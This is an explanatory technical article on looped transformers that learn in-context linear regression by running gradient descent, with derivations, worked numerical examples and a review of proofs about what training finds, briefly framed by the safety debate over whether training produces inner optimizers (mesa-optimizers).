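# Looped transformers that learn multi-step optimization in context, and what they show about mesa-optimization

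## What are looped transformers, and why train them on regression problems?

A looped transformer is a neural network that applies the same block of layers, with the same weights, to an input several times in succession. An ordinary transformer, the design behind today's large language models, sends its input through each layer once, and each layer has its own weights. Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups studied small transformers on regression problems given in the prompt. Each prompt contained a few dozen input-output pairs from a hidden function, then a new input whose output the model had to predict. Some looped models learned to solve these problems iteratively, improving an estimate with each pass through the block. In the simplest case, each pass is provably one step of gradient descent, the standard method for fitting a model to data by repeated small corrections.

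The result interests AI safety researchers because gradient descent is an optimization procedure, and they have argued for years over whether training can produce a network that contains its own optimizer. Looped models trained on regression are one of the few cases where the inner procedure is simple enough to write in one line of algebra and check.

### Layers and loops

A transformer works on a list of tokens, each of them a vector of numbers. In a language model a token stands for a word or a piece of one; in the regression experiments it simply holds the numbers of a data point. Write the token vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $Z$, the hidden state. A layer edits this matrix in two stages. The first stage, attention, moves information between tokens. In the notation of Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, with a single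 attention head, it computes

$$\mathrm{Attn}(Z) = Z + V Z \,\mathrm{softmax}(Z^\top K^\top Q Z).$$

The matrices $K$ and $Q$ give every pair of tokens a relevance score, the softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that sum to one, and $V$ determines what content the tokens pass along. The second stage is a small feed-forward network that transforms each token separately. Training sets $K$, $Q$, $V$ and the feed-forward weights, which then stay fixed. But the product $Z^\top K^\top Q Z$ multiplies the prompt by itself, so the network can still compute quantities that depend on how the data points in that prompt relate to one another, as fitting a line to them requires.

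To loop the network, one takes a block $f_\theta$ of $L$ layers and feeds its output back in as input:

$$Z^{(r)} = f_\theta\big(Z^{(r-1)}\big), \qquad r = 1, \dots, R.$$

According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), looping $L$ layers $R$ times gives an effective depth of $R \cdot L$ without adding parameters. But each loop has to wait for the one before it, so $R$ loops take about $R$ times as long as one. Many designs loop only part of the network. For those, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) write in *There Is No Free Loop* that re-running $m$ of a model's $N$ layers once multiplies the compute per token by about $(N+m)/N$.

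Sharing weights across depth goes back at least to *Universal Transformers* (2018), which borrowed the idea from recurrent and convolutional networks and added a mechanism for halting early. By late 2026, released language models were using it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a model small enough for a laptop that runs its middle layers three times for every token. The model stores 24 layers and loops the middle 12, for a total of 48 layer passes, according to *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026) from the Russian technology site iXBT. Within days, the Chinese company Z.ai offered its first looped model, according to the programmer Simon Willison in *GLM-5.4* (2026). The regression experiments use a much simpler model that applies a single block (often a single layer) repeatedly.

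The loop count $R$ is not part of the weights, so an engineer can train a model with 20 loops and then run it with 50, though the extra 30 may not help. Sukthanker and Cameron, surveying large looped language models, report gains from extra iterations within the range of depths seen in training. A research version of Inkling 2 Mini improved beyond that range on one test of sequential logic, with gains up to 10 passes after training on at most 5. For regression, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) found in *Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* that a looped model's predictions could stay stable well past the trained number of loops if the block received the original prompt again at every pass. Without the repeated prompt, the predictions became much worse soon after the trained count.

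### The in-context regression task

Language models can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. This ability, called in-context learning, is hard to study in natural language because it is rarely clear how a task in the prompt relates to what the model saw in training. Garg and colleagues (2022) removed language from the problem in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* by training transformers from scratch to fit functions.

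In the linear version of their task, one prompt comes about as follows. A program draws a hidden weight vector $w^*$ of $d$ numbers at random. It draws inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, also at random, and computes an output for each, $y_i = w^{*\top} x_i$. The model receives the pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ and then a query input $x_q$ without its output. It never receives $w^*$. Training penalises the squared error

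$$\big(\hat{y}_q - w^{*\top} x_q\big)^2,$$

where $\hat{y}_q$ is the model's prediction. The average of this error over all the prompts that the program could generate is the population loss. With $d = 2$ and $w^* = (2, -1)$, for instance, the prompt might show that $(1, 0)$ goes to 2 and $(0, 1)$ goes to −1, and then ask about $(3, 1)$. The right answer is 5.

The task is worth studying because every prompt has a new $w^*$. A model that had memorized one particular $w^*$ would do badly on the next prompt, so training can only reward a general method for getting from examples to a prediction. Memorizing many vectors wouldn't help much either. Yang and colleagues, who use the same set-up, take $d = 20$ and 40 examples, with all entries drawn from a standard normal distribution. A table of just the possible sign combinations for the 20 hidden weights would need $2^{20}$ entries, about a million,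 and a model that used only the correct signs would still have about 36% of the squared error it would get by always predicting zero. Garg and colleagues' transformer, a 12-layer model of the GPT-2 type, predicted about as accurately as least squares, the textbook method for the problem.

Regression is also useful for studying what happens inside a network. Mathematicians have understood the problem for two centuries and have several algorithms for it. Each algorithm gives a definite number for every prompt, and the iterative ones also give one after every step, so a researcher can compare these numbers with the model's own.

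### Least squares and gradient descent

Put the example inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$ with $d$ rows and $n$ columns, and stack the outputs in a vector $y$. Least squares picks the $w$ that minimises the sum of squared errors on the examples. If there are at least as many examples as dimensions and the inputs point in enough different directions, the solution is

$$\hat{w} = (XX^\top)^{-1} X y.$$

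The outputs in this task contain no noise, so $\hat{w}$ equals $w^*$ and the prediction $\hat{w}^\top x_q$ is exact. Computing $\hat{w}$ requires inverting the $d \times d$ matrix $XX^\top$.

Gradient descent gets to the same place without inverting anything. It starts from a guess, usually $w_0 = 0$, works out in which direction the average squared error rises fastest, and moves a little the other way:

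$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{n} X\big(X^\top w_t - y\big).$$

The bracket holds the current errors on the examples. Multiplying by $X$ turns them into a correction to $w$, and the step size $\eta$ scales the correction. (The factor of 2 from differentiating a square has gone into $\eta$.)

How fast this works depends on the shape of the data. Write $\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{n} XX^\top$ for the covariance matrix of the inputs in the prompt. Substituting $y = X^\top w^*$ into the update gives

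$$w_{t+1} - w^* = (I - \eta \hat\Sigma)(w_t - w^*).$$

Every step therefore multiplies the remaining error by the same matrix. Along a direction in which $\hat\Sigma$ has eigenvalue $\lambda$ (roughly, in which the inputs have spread $\lambda$) the error shrinks by the factor $1 - \eta\lambda$. Where the inputs vary a lot it shrinks quickly, and where they hardly vary it barely moves. Raising $\eta$ helps the slow directions only up to a point, because once $\eta$ exceeds $2/\lambda_{\max}$ the error in the steepest direction grows at every step instead of shrinking. With the safe choice $\eta = 1/\lambda_{\max}$, the slowest direction keeps a fraction $1 - 1/\kappa$ of its error per step, where

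$$\kappa = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

is the condition number. At $\kappa = 2$, seven steps bring the error in every direction below 1% of its starting value. At $\kappa = 100$ it takes about 460. The number of steps grows in proportion to $\kappa$, and if each layer performs one step then so does the number of layers, as Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?*, point out.

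A preconditioner is the usual remedy. It is a matrix $A$ that takes the place of the single number $\eta$ and rescales the gradient differently in different directions:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - A \, \frac{1}{n} X\big(X^\top w_t - y\big).$$

Each step now multiplies the error by the matrix $I - A\hat\Sigma$. If $A$ were exactly $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$, that matrix would be zero and one step from the origin would reach $w^*$, but this is just least squares again, with the same inverse to compute. A network that stores $A$ in its weights can't match it to each prompt, because training fixes the weights before the prompt arrives and $\hat\Sigma$ differs from prompt to prompt. Gatmiry and colleagues observe that a sensible fixed choice is $A = \Sigma^{*-1}$, the inverse covariance of the distribution from which all the inputs come, since $\hat\Sigma$ is close to $\Sigma^*$ when there are many examples.

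With few examples, $\hat\Sigma$ is not very close to $\Sigma^*$. In the set-up with 20 dimensions and 40 examples, $\Sigma^*$ is the identity matrix, so the inputs have no preferred direction for a fixed preconditioner to correct. Yet the standard formula for large random matrices predicts that the eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma$ range from about 0.09 to 2.9, a condition number of around 34. A fixed $A$ can account for what all prompts have in common, but the model needs repeated steps to handle what is specific to each prompt.

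A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, which suits gradient descent because each step repeats the same computation. Yang and colleagues argue that matrix inversion is harder for transformers to learn than matrix multiplication, and gradient descent needs only multiplication. An unlooped transformer could also run gradient descent, but it would have to learn the update separately in each layer, whereas a looped one learns it once. In their experiments on linear regression, a one-layer looped model with 0.79 million parameters matched the error of a 12-layer unlooped model with 9.48 million. This hints that the looped model learned an iterative procedure, but similar error rates are weak evidence of which procedure it uses.

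### Representing, learning and running an algorithm

Statements like "transformers do gradient descent" can mean at least three things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

The weakest claim is that a network *can represent* the algorithm, meaning that some setting of its weights makes it compute the right steps. One can prove this by giving the weights. Giannou and colleagues set the weights of a looped transformer by hand so that it emulates a small computer with a single instruction, which subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to a different line of the program if the result is zero or less. That instruction is enough, in principle, to write any program. The prompt holds the program, its memory and a scratchpad. Because the network runs in a loop, it needs no more layers for a long program than for a short one. The one-instruction machine needs only nine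 layers. Other versions, with thirteen layers, approximately invert matrices or train a small neural network by gradient descent inside the forward pass. Giannou and colleagues warn that their construction has nothing in common with the way anyone trains a real language model.

A stronger claim is that *training finds* the algorithm. Nearly all settings of the weights do nothing useful, and even among those that do well on a task, the one a theorist wrote down may be hard to reach. Gatmiry and colleagues note that looped models may be especially hard to train, because surplus parameters usually make training easier and weight sharing removes most of them. Proofs that training still succeeds exist for simplified models. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) gives one for a different problem, finding the direction along which a data set varies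 most. The power method solves this problem by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the same matrix. The paper proves that gradient descent drives looped models whose attention lacks the softmax towards the power method, with one iteration per loop.

A further claim is that *a given trained network runs* the algorithm. A theorem about a simplified model does not establish this for a network with softmax attention and feed-forward layers. Low error does not establish it either, because different algorithms can give the same answers. For example, gradient descent run for enough steps reaches the least-squares solution. Nor does sharing weights across loops guarantee that every loop performs the same operation. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained looped transformers to follow a path through a graph and name the node eight steps on, with feedback only on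 the final answer. When they decoded a prediction after every loop, the same model advanced mostly one node per loop on some walks and mostly two on others. The hidden state entering the block differed, and it affected which operation the block carried out. Showing that a trained loop takes one step of gradient descent per pass therefore requires examining the intermediate states and intervening on them.

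The same distinctions apply to the debate about mesa-optimizers, trained models that themselves search for solutions scoring well on an objective they represent internally. According to Gatmiry and colleagues' summary, von Oswald and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a transformer learning in context builds an internal loss from the examples and then minimizes it step by step. Showing that networks can represent such a process tells safety researchers little more than that it is possible. But if ordinary training on prediction error produces one, then an optimizer can appear in a network without anyone designing it, and it becomes reasonable to ask what else training might produce in the same way.

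## How can one loop carry out one step of gradient descent?

A gradient step for linear regression consists of matrix products between the inputs and the current errors, and attention computes such products. In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues gave attention weights that make each layer perform exactly one such step, so a stack of layers performs several. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) extended the construction to steps with a preconditioner. Gatmiry and colleagues then applied it to looped models, which use the same weights for every step. All three constructions use linear attention, which leaves out the softmax.

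### The prompt matrix and its update

The prompt enters the network as a matrix with $d+1$ rows and $n+1$ columns:

$$Z_0 = \begin{bmatrix} X & x_q \\ y^\top & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each of the first $n$ columns is one example, with the input on top and its output below. The last column is the query, with a zero in place of the missing output. We call the bottom row the label row and its last entry the query slot.

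One loop of linear attention changes this matrix to

$$Z_{t+1} = Z_t - \frac{1}{n}\, P Z_t M \big(Z_t^\top Q Z_t\big).$$

Here $Q$ is the product of the key and query matrices, so $Z_t^\top Q Z_t$ holds a relevance score for every pair of columns, and $P$ determines what content the columns pass along. $M$ is the identity matrix with its last diagonal entry replaced by zero, and it stops the query column from passing anything to the others. Now choose

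$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{bmatrix} A & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

where $A$ is a symmetric $d \times d$ matrix. With this $Q$, the score between columns $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top A x_j$, which depends on the inputs and not on the labels. With this $P$, the columns pass along only their entries in the label row, and the results go only into the label row. The upper rows receive an update of zero, so $X$ and $x_q$ stay as they were, and the scores are the same in every loop.

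Write $r_t$ for the first $n$ entries of the label row after $t$ loops, and $s_t$ for the query slot. Multiplying out the update gives

$$r_{t+1}^\top = r_t^\top - \frac{1}{n}\, r_t^\top X^\top A X, \qquad s_{t+1} = s_t - \frac{1}{n}\, r_t^\top X^\top A x_q.$$

Each column subtracts a weighted sum of the examples' label entries from its own label entry, using the scores as weights. Some scores must be negative, because an example whose input points away from the query should move the prediction the opposite way. A single softmax head could not do this, since its weights are always positive.

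### Why this is gradient descent

Let $w_0 = 0, w_1, w_2, \dots$ be the weight vectors that gradient descent with preconditioner $A$ produces on the examples in the prompt. The claim is that after $t$ loops

$$r_t = y - X^\top w_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_t = -\,w_t^\top x_q.$$

The label row holds the residuals (each label minus the prediction from the current $w_t$), and the query slot holds the current prediction for the query with its sign reversed.

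The proof is by induction. At $t = 0$ the weight vector is zero, the residuals are the labels themselves and the prediction is zero, which is exactly how $Z_0$ starts. Suppose the claim holds after $t$ loops. The bracket in the gradient step, $X^\top w_t - y$, is then $-r_t$, and the step reads

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n} A X r_t.$$

Putting the claim for $t$ into the two updates gives

$$r_{t+1}^\top = y^\top - w_t^\top X - \frac{1}{n}(A X r_t)^\top X = y^\top - w_{t+1}^\top X,$$

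$$s_{t+1} = -\,w_t^\top x_q - \frac{1}{n}(A X r_t)^\top x_q = -\,w_{t+1}^\top x_q,$$

which is the claim for $t+1$. The model reads out the query slot, flips the sign, and so predicts $w_t^\top x_q$.

The equality holds exactly for any number of inputs from any distribution, even if the labels are not a linear function of the inputs. Gatmiry and colleagues prove a version in which each layer has its own matrix $A$, so an unlooped transformer can run gradient descent with a different preconditioner at every step. A looped transformer reuses the same weights, so its preconditioner stays the same throughout.

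The network never stores $w_t$ in $Z_t$, only the error $w_t$ makes on each example and its prediction for the query. In their proof, Ahn and colleagues observe that the query column and the example columns undergo the same update, so if $x_q$ equaled one of the example inputs, the query slot and that example's label entry would change by the same amount in every loop. A single linear function of the input therefore accounts for all the changes in the label row, and its vector of coefficients is $-w_t$. Someone looking for the weight vector inside such a model would have to compute it from the residuals, as $w_t = (XX^\top)^{-1}X(y - r_t)$, which is possible when the example inputs span all $d$ dimensions.

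### A one-dimensional example

Take two examples, inputs 1 and 2 with labels 2 and 4, and a query of 3. The hidden rule is $y = 2x$ and the right answer is 6. Let $A = 0.2$. In the first loop the scores between the query and the two examples are $0.2 \times 1 \times 3 = 0.6$ and $0.2 \times 2 \times 3 = 1.2$. The query slot therefore changes by $-\frac{1}{2}(2 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 1.2) = -3$, and the model's first prediction is 3. Further loops give:

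| Loops | Label entries of the examples | Query slot | Implied $w_t$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5, 1 | −4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.5 | −5.25 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

The mean squared input is $(1 + 4)/2 = 2.5$, so each loop multiplies the remaining error by $1 - 0.2 \times 2.5 = 0.5$. After ten loops the prediction is 5.994.

In this example, the mask $M$ keeps the query from counting as a third example with a label of 0, which would otherwise happen because the query slot has the form of a residual, $0 - w_t^\top x_q$. Without the mask, the first loop would be the same, because the slot starts at zero. But from the second loop on, the false label would also affect the updates to $w_t$, and the predictions would settle near 2.1 instead of 6.

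### When the loops converge

Now triple the inputs and labels of the two examples, so that inputs 3 and 6 have labels 6 and 12, and leave the query at 3. The rule is still $y = 2x$ and the answer is still 6. Least squares would find $w = 2$ as easily as before, since nothing has changed except the units. But the mean squared input is now 22.5, and each loop multiplies the error by

$$1 - 0.2 \times 22.5 = -3.5.$$

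Over successive passes, the implied weight goes 9, −22.5, 87.75 and the predictions go 27, −67.5, 263.25. Each pass still performs standard gradient descent, but the step size is far too large for this prompt.

In $d$ dimensions, with labels that fit a linear rule exactly, each loop multiplies the error $w_t - w^*$ by the matrix $I - A\hat\Sigma$, where $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs in the prompt. If all eigenvalues of $A$ are positive, $A\hat\Sigma$ has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix $A^{1/2}\hat\Sigma A^{1/2}$, so they are real and never negative. Let $\mu$ be one of them. After $t$ loops the matching part of the error has shrunk or grown by the factor $(1-\mu)^t$, which goes to zero exactly when

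$$0 < \mu < 2.$$

At $\mu = 1$, a single loop removes that part of the error. Between 1 and 2, each loop overshoots the answer, but by less each time. Above 2, the overshoot grows with each loop. An eigenvalue of zero means that the examples do not vary in some direction, which always happens when there are fewer examples than dimensions. The loops then leave that part of $w_t$ at zero, and the prediction is wrong if the query has a component in that direction.

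When $A$ is a plain step size $\eta$, this is the limit of $2/\lambda_{\max}$ from section 1, and an experimenter who controls the data can stay below it. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026), for example, draws the input variances between 0.25 and 1 and uses a step size of 0.01, two hundred times smaller than the limit. Gatmiry and colleagues use the condition to bound the error on prompts unlike those in training. Their optimal looped model has $A$ close to $\Sigma^{*-1}$, the inverse covariance of the training distribution. If a new prompt's covariance lies between $\zeta\Sigma^*$ and $(2-\zeta)\Sigma^*$ for some $\zeta$ between 0 and 1, their bound on the squared error falls roughly as $(1-\zeta)^{2L}$ with $L$ loops. The proof covers a prompt with 1.9 times the usual variance, though convergence is slow. It does not cover twice the variance, where the exact update stops reducing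 the error.

### Why no fixed preconditioner suits every prompt

Training fixes $A$ before the prompt arrives, so the network cannot set it to the ideal $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$ for each prompt. In the one-dimensional example, the ideal $A$ is 0.4 for the original prompt and about 0.044 for the tripled one. With $A = 0.4$, the tripled prompt diverges even faster than it did with $A = 0.2$. With $A = 0.044$, the original prompt takes 40 loops to bring its error below 1%, compared with seven for $A = 0.2$. The best compromise is $A = 0.08$, with which each loop leaves 80% of the previous error on both prompts (with alternating sign on the tripled one), so both take 21 loops.

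Prompts drawn from one distribution also differ in this way, but less. In the set-up from section 1, with 20 dimensions and 40 examples, the eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma$ range up to about 2.9. Setting $A$ to the inverse of the true covariance, $\Sigma^{*-1} = I$, would make the loop diverge on a typical prompt, because each pass would multiply the error in the steepest direction by about −1.9. This inverse is a good preconditioner for repeated steps only when the examples greatly outnumber the dimensions.

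A network can partly solve this problem if $P$ also has a nonzero upper-left block, because each pass then changes the inputs as well as the labels. Ahn and colleagues analyse this case. If the new block and $A$ are suitable multiples of the identity, a pass replaces $X$ by $(I - c\hat\Sigma)X$ for some positive $c$, and does the same to $x_q$. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. For instance, if $\hat\Sigma$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.1 and $c = 0.3$, one pass changes them to 0.49 and 0.094, and the condition number falls from 10 to about 5. A fixed $A$ can't make this correction, because it depends on the prompt's own covariance. Von Oswald and colleagues called the resulting algorithm GD++ and observed it in trained multi-layer models.

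### What training finds in a single layer

So far a person has chosen the weights, but a model can also learn to perform a gradient step through training. According to Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, von Oswald and colleagues found by experiment that a model with one layer of linear attention, which amounts to a single loop, learns to perform one gradient step when trained on random regression prompts. In the summer of 2023, three groups independently proved that one step is the best such a layer can do.

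Mahankali and colleagues show why. They add noise to the labels, in which case the best possible predictor is ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. Whatever its parameters, a single layer of linear attention predicts $v^\top x_q$ for some vector $v$ that it computes from the examples. They prove that the population loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between $v$ and the ridge solution. The layer cannot bring that distance to zero, because the ridge solution involves a matrix inverse and $v$ is at most quadratic in the inputs. When the inputs have no preferred direction, the closest it can get is

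$$v = \eta \sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i$$

for one particular $\eta$, and this is precisely where a gradient step from zero lands.

For noiseless labels and inputs with covariance $\Sigma^*$, Ahn and colleagues derive the optimal matrix:

$$A = \Big(\tfrac{n+1}{n}\,\Sigma^* + \tfrac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^*}{n}\, I\Big)^{-1}.$$

This is close to $\Sigma^{*-1}$ when the prompt has many examples. The trace term makes the step smaller when there are few, because the covariance in the prompt is then an unreliable estimate of the true one. In the set-up with 20 dimensions and 40 examples, the formula gives $A = 0.656\,I$, and one step with that matrix leaves about 34% of the squared error from always predicting zero. "Optimal" here means the best one layer can do, and least squares on the same prompt would make no error.

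Training might not reach the best weights, because the prediction depends on the product of $P$ and $Q$, which makes the loss non-convex. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that gradient flow still reaches them, converging to the matrix in the formula above. For inputs with no preferred direction, their solution differs from von Oswald and colleagues' hand-made weights only in the step size. The proof assumes a convenient starting point, where the blocks of $P$ and $Q$ that the construction needs to be zero are already zero. They stay zero throughout, so training only has to find $A$ and one scale factor. The theorem does not cover random starting values for those blocks, though von Oswald and colleagues' experiments suggest that the structure emerges even without starting at zero.

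The form of the learned procedure depends little on how the labels are generated. Mahankali and colleagues replaced the linear rule in the training prompts with nonlinear ones, including neural networks of any depth with random weights, and proved that the best single layer still takes one gradient step on a linear least-squares problem. The inner objective depends at least as much on what the layer can compute as on the functions that produced the data, which bears on whether such a model should be called a "mesa-optimizer".

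Ahn and colleagues report von Oswald and colleagues' finding that softmax attention generally predicts worse than linear attention on this task and needs more heads to catch up. Extra heads can help because, when the scores are small, softmax weights are roughly a constant plus a term proportional to the scores. Subtracting one head's output from another's cancels the constant and leaves nearly linear attention, including negative weights. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) proves that multi-head softmax attention recovers the predictor that linear attention learns, provided the inputs have no preferred direction. For inputs that do have one, it reports a two-head experiment and conjectures that the result is close to the preconditioned step. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) compares training a softmax layer on long prompts with training a linear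 layer on infinitely long ones, where the convergence argument of Zhang and colleagues still applies.

### Where the single step goes wrong

The trained layer's matrix is fixed, so rescaling the data throws off its predictions, as in the one-dimensional example. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the inputs in a test prompt are $c$ times as large as in training, with the labels following the same linear rule, the prediction is $c^2$ times too large. In the one-dimensional example, tripling the data moved the first estimate of $w$ from 1 to 9. Rescaling the inputs doesn't change least-squares predictions, so the trained layer is not running least squares, even where its predictions look similar. The matrix also depends on the length of the training prompts. Given an unlimited number of examples, the model with $A = 0.656\,I$ would still predict only 65.6% of the right answer, because it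 would still use the smaller step suited to 40 examples.

Later work finds the same dependence on the training covariance in other models. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) reports that its approximation to softmax attention is robust to a change in the average input but not in the covariance. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) trains linear attention and several other variants from scratch, and all of them degrade sharply away from the training distribution. The mean squared error of linear attention on linear regression climbs from $9 \times 10^{-6}$ to almost 30 as the shift grows.

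Zhang and colleagues prove that when the covariance varies during training, gradient flow still reaches the best single layer, but even that layer predicts poorly. In their example, the variance $\lambda$ of each input coordinate is drawn afresh for every prompt from an exponential distribution with mean 1. With very long prompts, the optimal matrix is then $\frac{1}{3}I$, and the average prediction is a third of the correct value. The matrix is small because prompts with large variances produce the largest errors and so contribute most to the loss. Larger GPT-2-type transformers did better in their experiments, especially when trained on varied covariances, but were still less accurate than least squares when the test covariance was nine times the usual scale.

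Running the same layer repeatedly would remove much of the error. With $A = \frac{1}{3}I$ and long prompts, each further loop multiplies the error in a coordinate by $1 - \lambda/3$, so the error shrinks as long as $\lambda$ is below 6. A draw from the exponential distribution exceeds 6 about once in 400 times. With 20 coordinates, the loop therefore diverges on about one prompt in twenty, even though $A$ is optimal for a single step.

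## Does training find multi-step gradient descent?

Training does find multi-step gradient descent, at least in a looped model in which researchers have fixed most of the weights in advance. A single layer of linear attention learns one gradient step, as the previous section described. Learning several steps with a loop is harder because the prediction depends on a high power of one matrix, and any mistake in that matrix affects every pass. Gatmiry and colleagues (ICML 2024) gave the first proof that training succeeds on this task with more than one layer.

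### What the model is free to learn

Gatmiry and colleagues take the linear looped model from section 2 and restrict its weights to the form

$$Q = \begin{bmatrix} A & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ u^\top & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Training can change only the $d \times d$ matrix $A$ and the vector $u$. In ten dimensions, that is 110 of the 242 entries in $P$ and $Q$. The others keep the values from the hand-made construction.

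With $u = 0$, the loop runs gradient descent with preconditioner $A$, exactly as before. A nonzero $u$ makes each example pass along part of its input together with its label entry. Working through the label-row update again gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + A\hat\Sigma\,(w^* + u - w_t).$$

The loop still takes gradient steps, but towards $w^* + u$ instead of $w^*$. The shift $u$ is the same on every prompt, whatever the hidden weights are.

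So every setting of the trainable weights gives some version of preconditioned gradient descent, and training cannot find any other algorithm. The theorem is narrower than its title suggests, since it covers only whether training finds a good preconditioner and removes the shift.

### The loss after L loops

Each training prompt has more examples than input dimensions. The inputs are drawn from a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma^*$, and the labels have no noise. The hidden vector $w^*$ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma^{*-1}$. This inverse covariance makes all directions equally important to the prediction, however much the inputs vary along them.

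After $L$ loops from $w_0 = 0$, the remaining error is

$$w^* - w_L = (I - A\hat\Sigma)^L w^* - \big[I - (I - A\hat\Sigma)^L\big]u.$$

Since $w^*$ averages to zero and is independent of the inputs, the two terms add separately to the mean squared error. The term with $u$ can only increase the error, so the best choice is $u = 0$. If the researchers generated the data using hidden vectors with a nonzero average, some nonzero $u$ would generally help.

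For $u = 0$, Gatmiry and colleagues write the population loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I - A^{1/2}\hat\Sigma A^{1/2}\big)^{2L}\Big].$$

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues, so the loss is the average of $\sum_i (1-\mu_i)^{2L}$, where the $\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues that determined convergence in section 2. The exponent is $2L$ because the loss squares the error. If every prompt had covariance exactly $\Sigma^*$, then $A = \Sigma^{*-1}$ would make every $\mu_i$ equal to 1 and the loss would be zero. The covariances of real prompts vary around $\Sigma^*$, so the best $A$ may differ from $\Sigma^{*-1}$, and the question is by how much.

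The main theorem answers this for long prompts. If

$$\frac{8Ld^2}{\sqrt n} \le 2^{-2L},$$

then every global minimizer has $u = 0$ and satisfies

$$(1-c)\,\Sigma^{*-1} \preceq A \preceq (1+c)\,\Sigma^{*-1}, \qquad c = 8\left(\frac{8Ld^2}{\sqrt n}\right)^{1/(2L)}.$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that the inequality holds in every direction. As the number of examples grows, $c$ goes to zero and $A$ approaches the inverse covariance.

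The proof expands the power $2L$ in the loss into powers of $\hat\Sigma$ up to order $2L$. For Gaussian inputs, the average of each power is a sum over all the ways of pairing its factors. Gatmiry and colleagues draw each pairing as a graph, count its cycles, and find that with many examples the sum stays close to the same power of $\Sigma^*$. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of $A^{1/2}\Sigma^*A^{1/2}$ therefore contributes about $(1-\lambda_i)^{2L}$ to the loss, with an error that shrinks as $n$ grows. If some $\lambda_i$ were far from 1, the loss would be higher than with $A = \Sigma^{*-1}$, so every $\lambda_i$ must be near 1 at the minimum.

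### A small rotation in the best preconditioner

For prompts of finite length, the best $A$ may not be symmetric. Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), solves the case of two dimensions and two loops exactly. The best $A$ is a multiple of the identity with fewer than 15 examples, but from 15 on it also contains a rotation, so each step turns slightly away from the gradient.

Weight sharing causes this. Two loops with $A = I$ multiply the error by $(I - \hat\Sigma)^2$, the square of a symmetric matrix, which cannot average to zero. A quarter turn applied twice reverses every vector, so mixing a little rotation into $A$ lowers that average. An unlooped model can get a similar effect by making one step slightly too long and the next slightly too short, but a looped model has to repeat the same step.

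The rotation is small. At 100 examples, Ott's formulas give a matrix with entries of about 0.96 on the diagonal and 0.09, with opposite signs, off the diagonal. The rotation shrinks further as prompts get longer, which agrees with the limit that Gatmiry and colleagues derive. A formula that Ott fitted to numerical experiments puts the threshold near 18 examples for ten dimensions and five loops.

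The trace formula misses this solution because it takes the square root of $A$, which assumes that $A$ is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. Even for such matrices, the formula is exact only when $A$ is a multiple of $\Sigma^{*-1}$, and otherwise it can understate the loss. This doesn't affect the theorem's conclusion about symmetric preconditioners, because the true loss is never below the formula and equals it at $\Sigma^{*-1}$, so the true loss also rules out any matrix that the formula rules out.

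### Why gradient flow reaches the minimum

Knowing where the minimum lies does not guarantee that training gets there, because the loss is not convex in $A$. For $\Sigma^* = I$, and with $u$ held at zero, Gatmiry and colleagues prove a condition called gradient dominance:

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(A)\|^2 \ge \tfrac{1}{16}\,\mathcal{L}(A)^{(2L-1)/L}.$$

It holds as long as the loss is above a floor that falls as prompts get longer. Above that floor, the gradient is never zero, so training can't get stuck on a plateau or in a poor local minimum.

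The exponent is easiest to understand in one dimension with unlimited examples, where the loss is $(1-a)^{2L}$ and its slope has size $2L|1-a|^{2L-1}$. The square of the slope is $4L^2(1-a)^{4L-2}$, which equals the loss raised to the power $(2L-1)/L$, multiplied by $4L^2$. Gatmiry and colleagues show that a similar relation holds in many dimensions and with randomly varying prompts.

Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared gradient. Gradient dominance therefore ensures that the time to reach a loss $\xi$ grows at most like $\xi^{-(L-1)/L}$, apart from a constant. For a loss of one millionth, this factor is 1,000 with two loops and about 63,000 with five.

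More loops slow training because they flatten the loss around its minimum. In the one-dimensional case, the ideal value of $a$ is 1, but with five loops, $a = 0.75$ already brings the loss to one in a million. With two loops, $a$ has to be within about 3% of the ideal to reach the same loss. A low loss from a model with many loops is thus weak evidence that it has learned the preconditioner accurately.

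### What the experiments found

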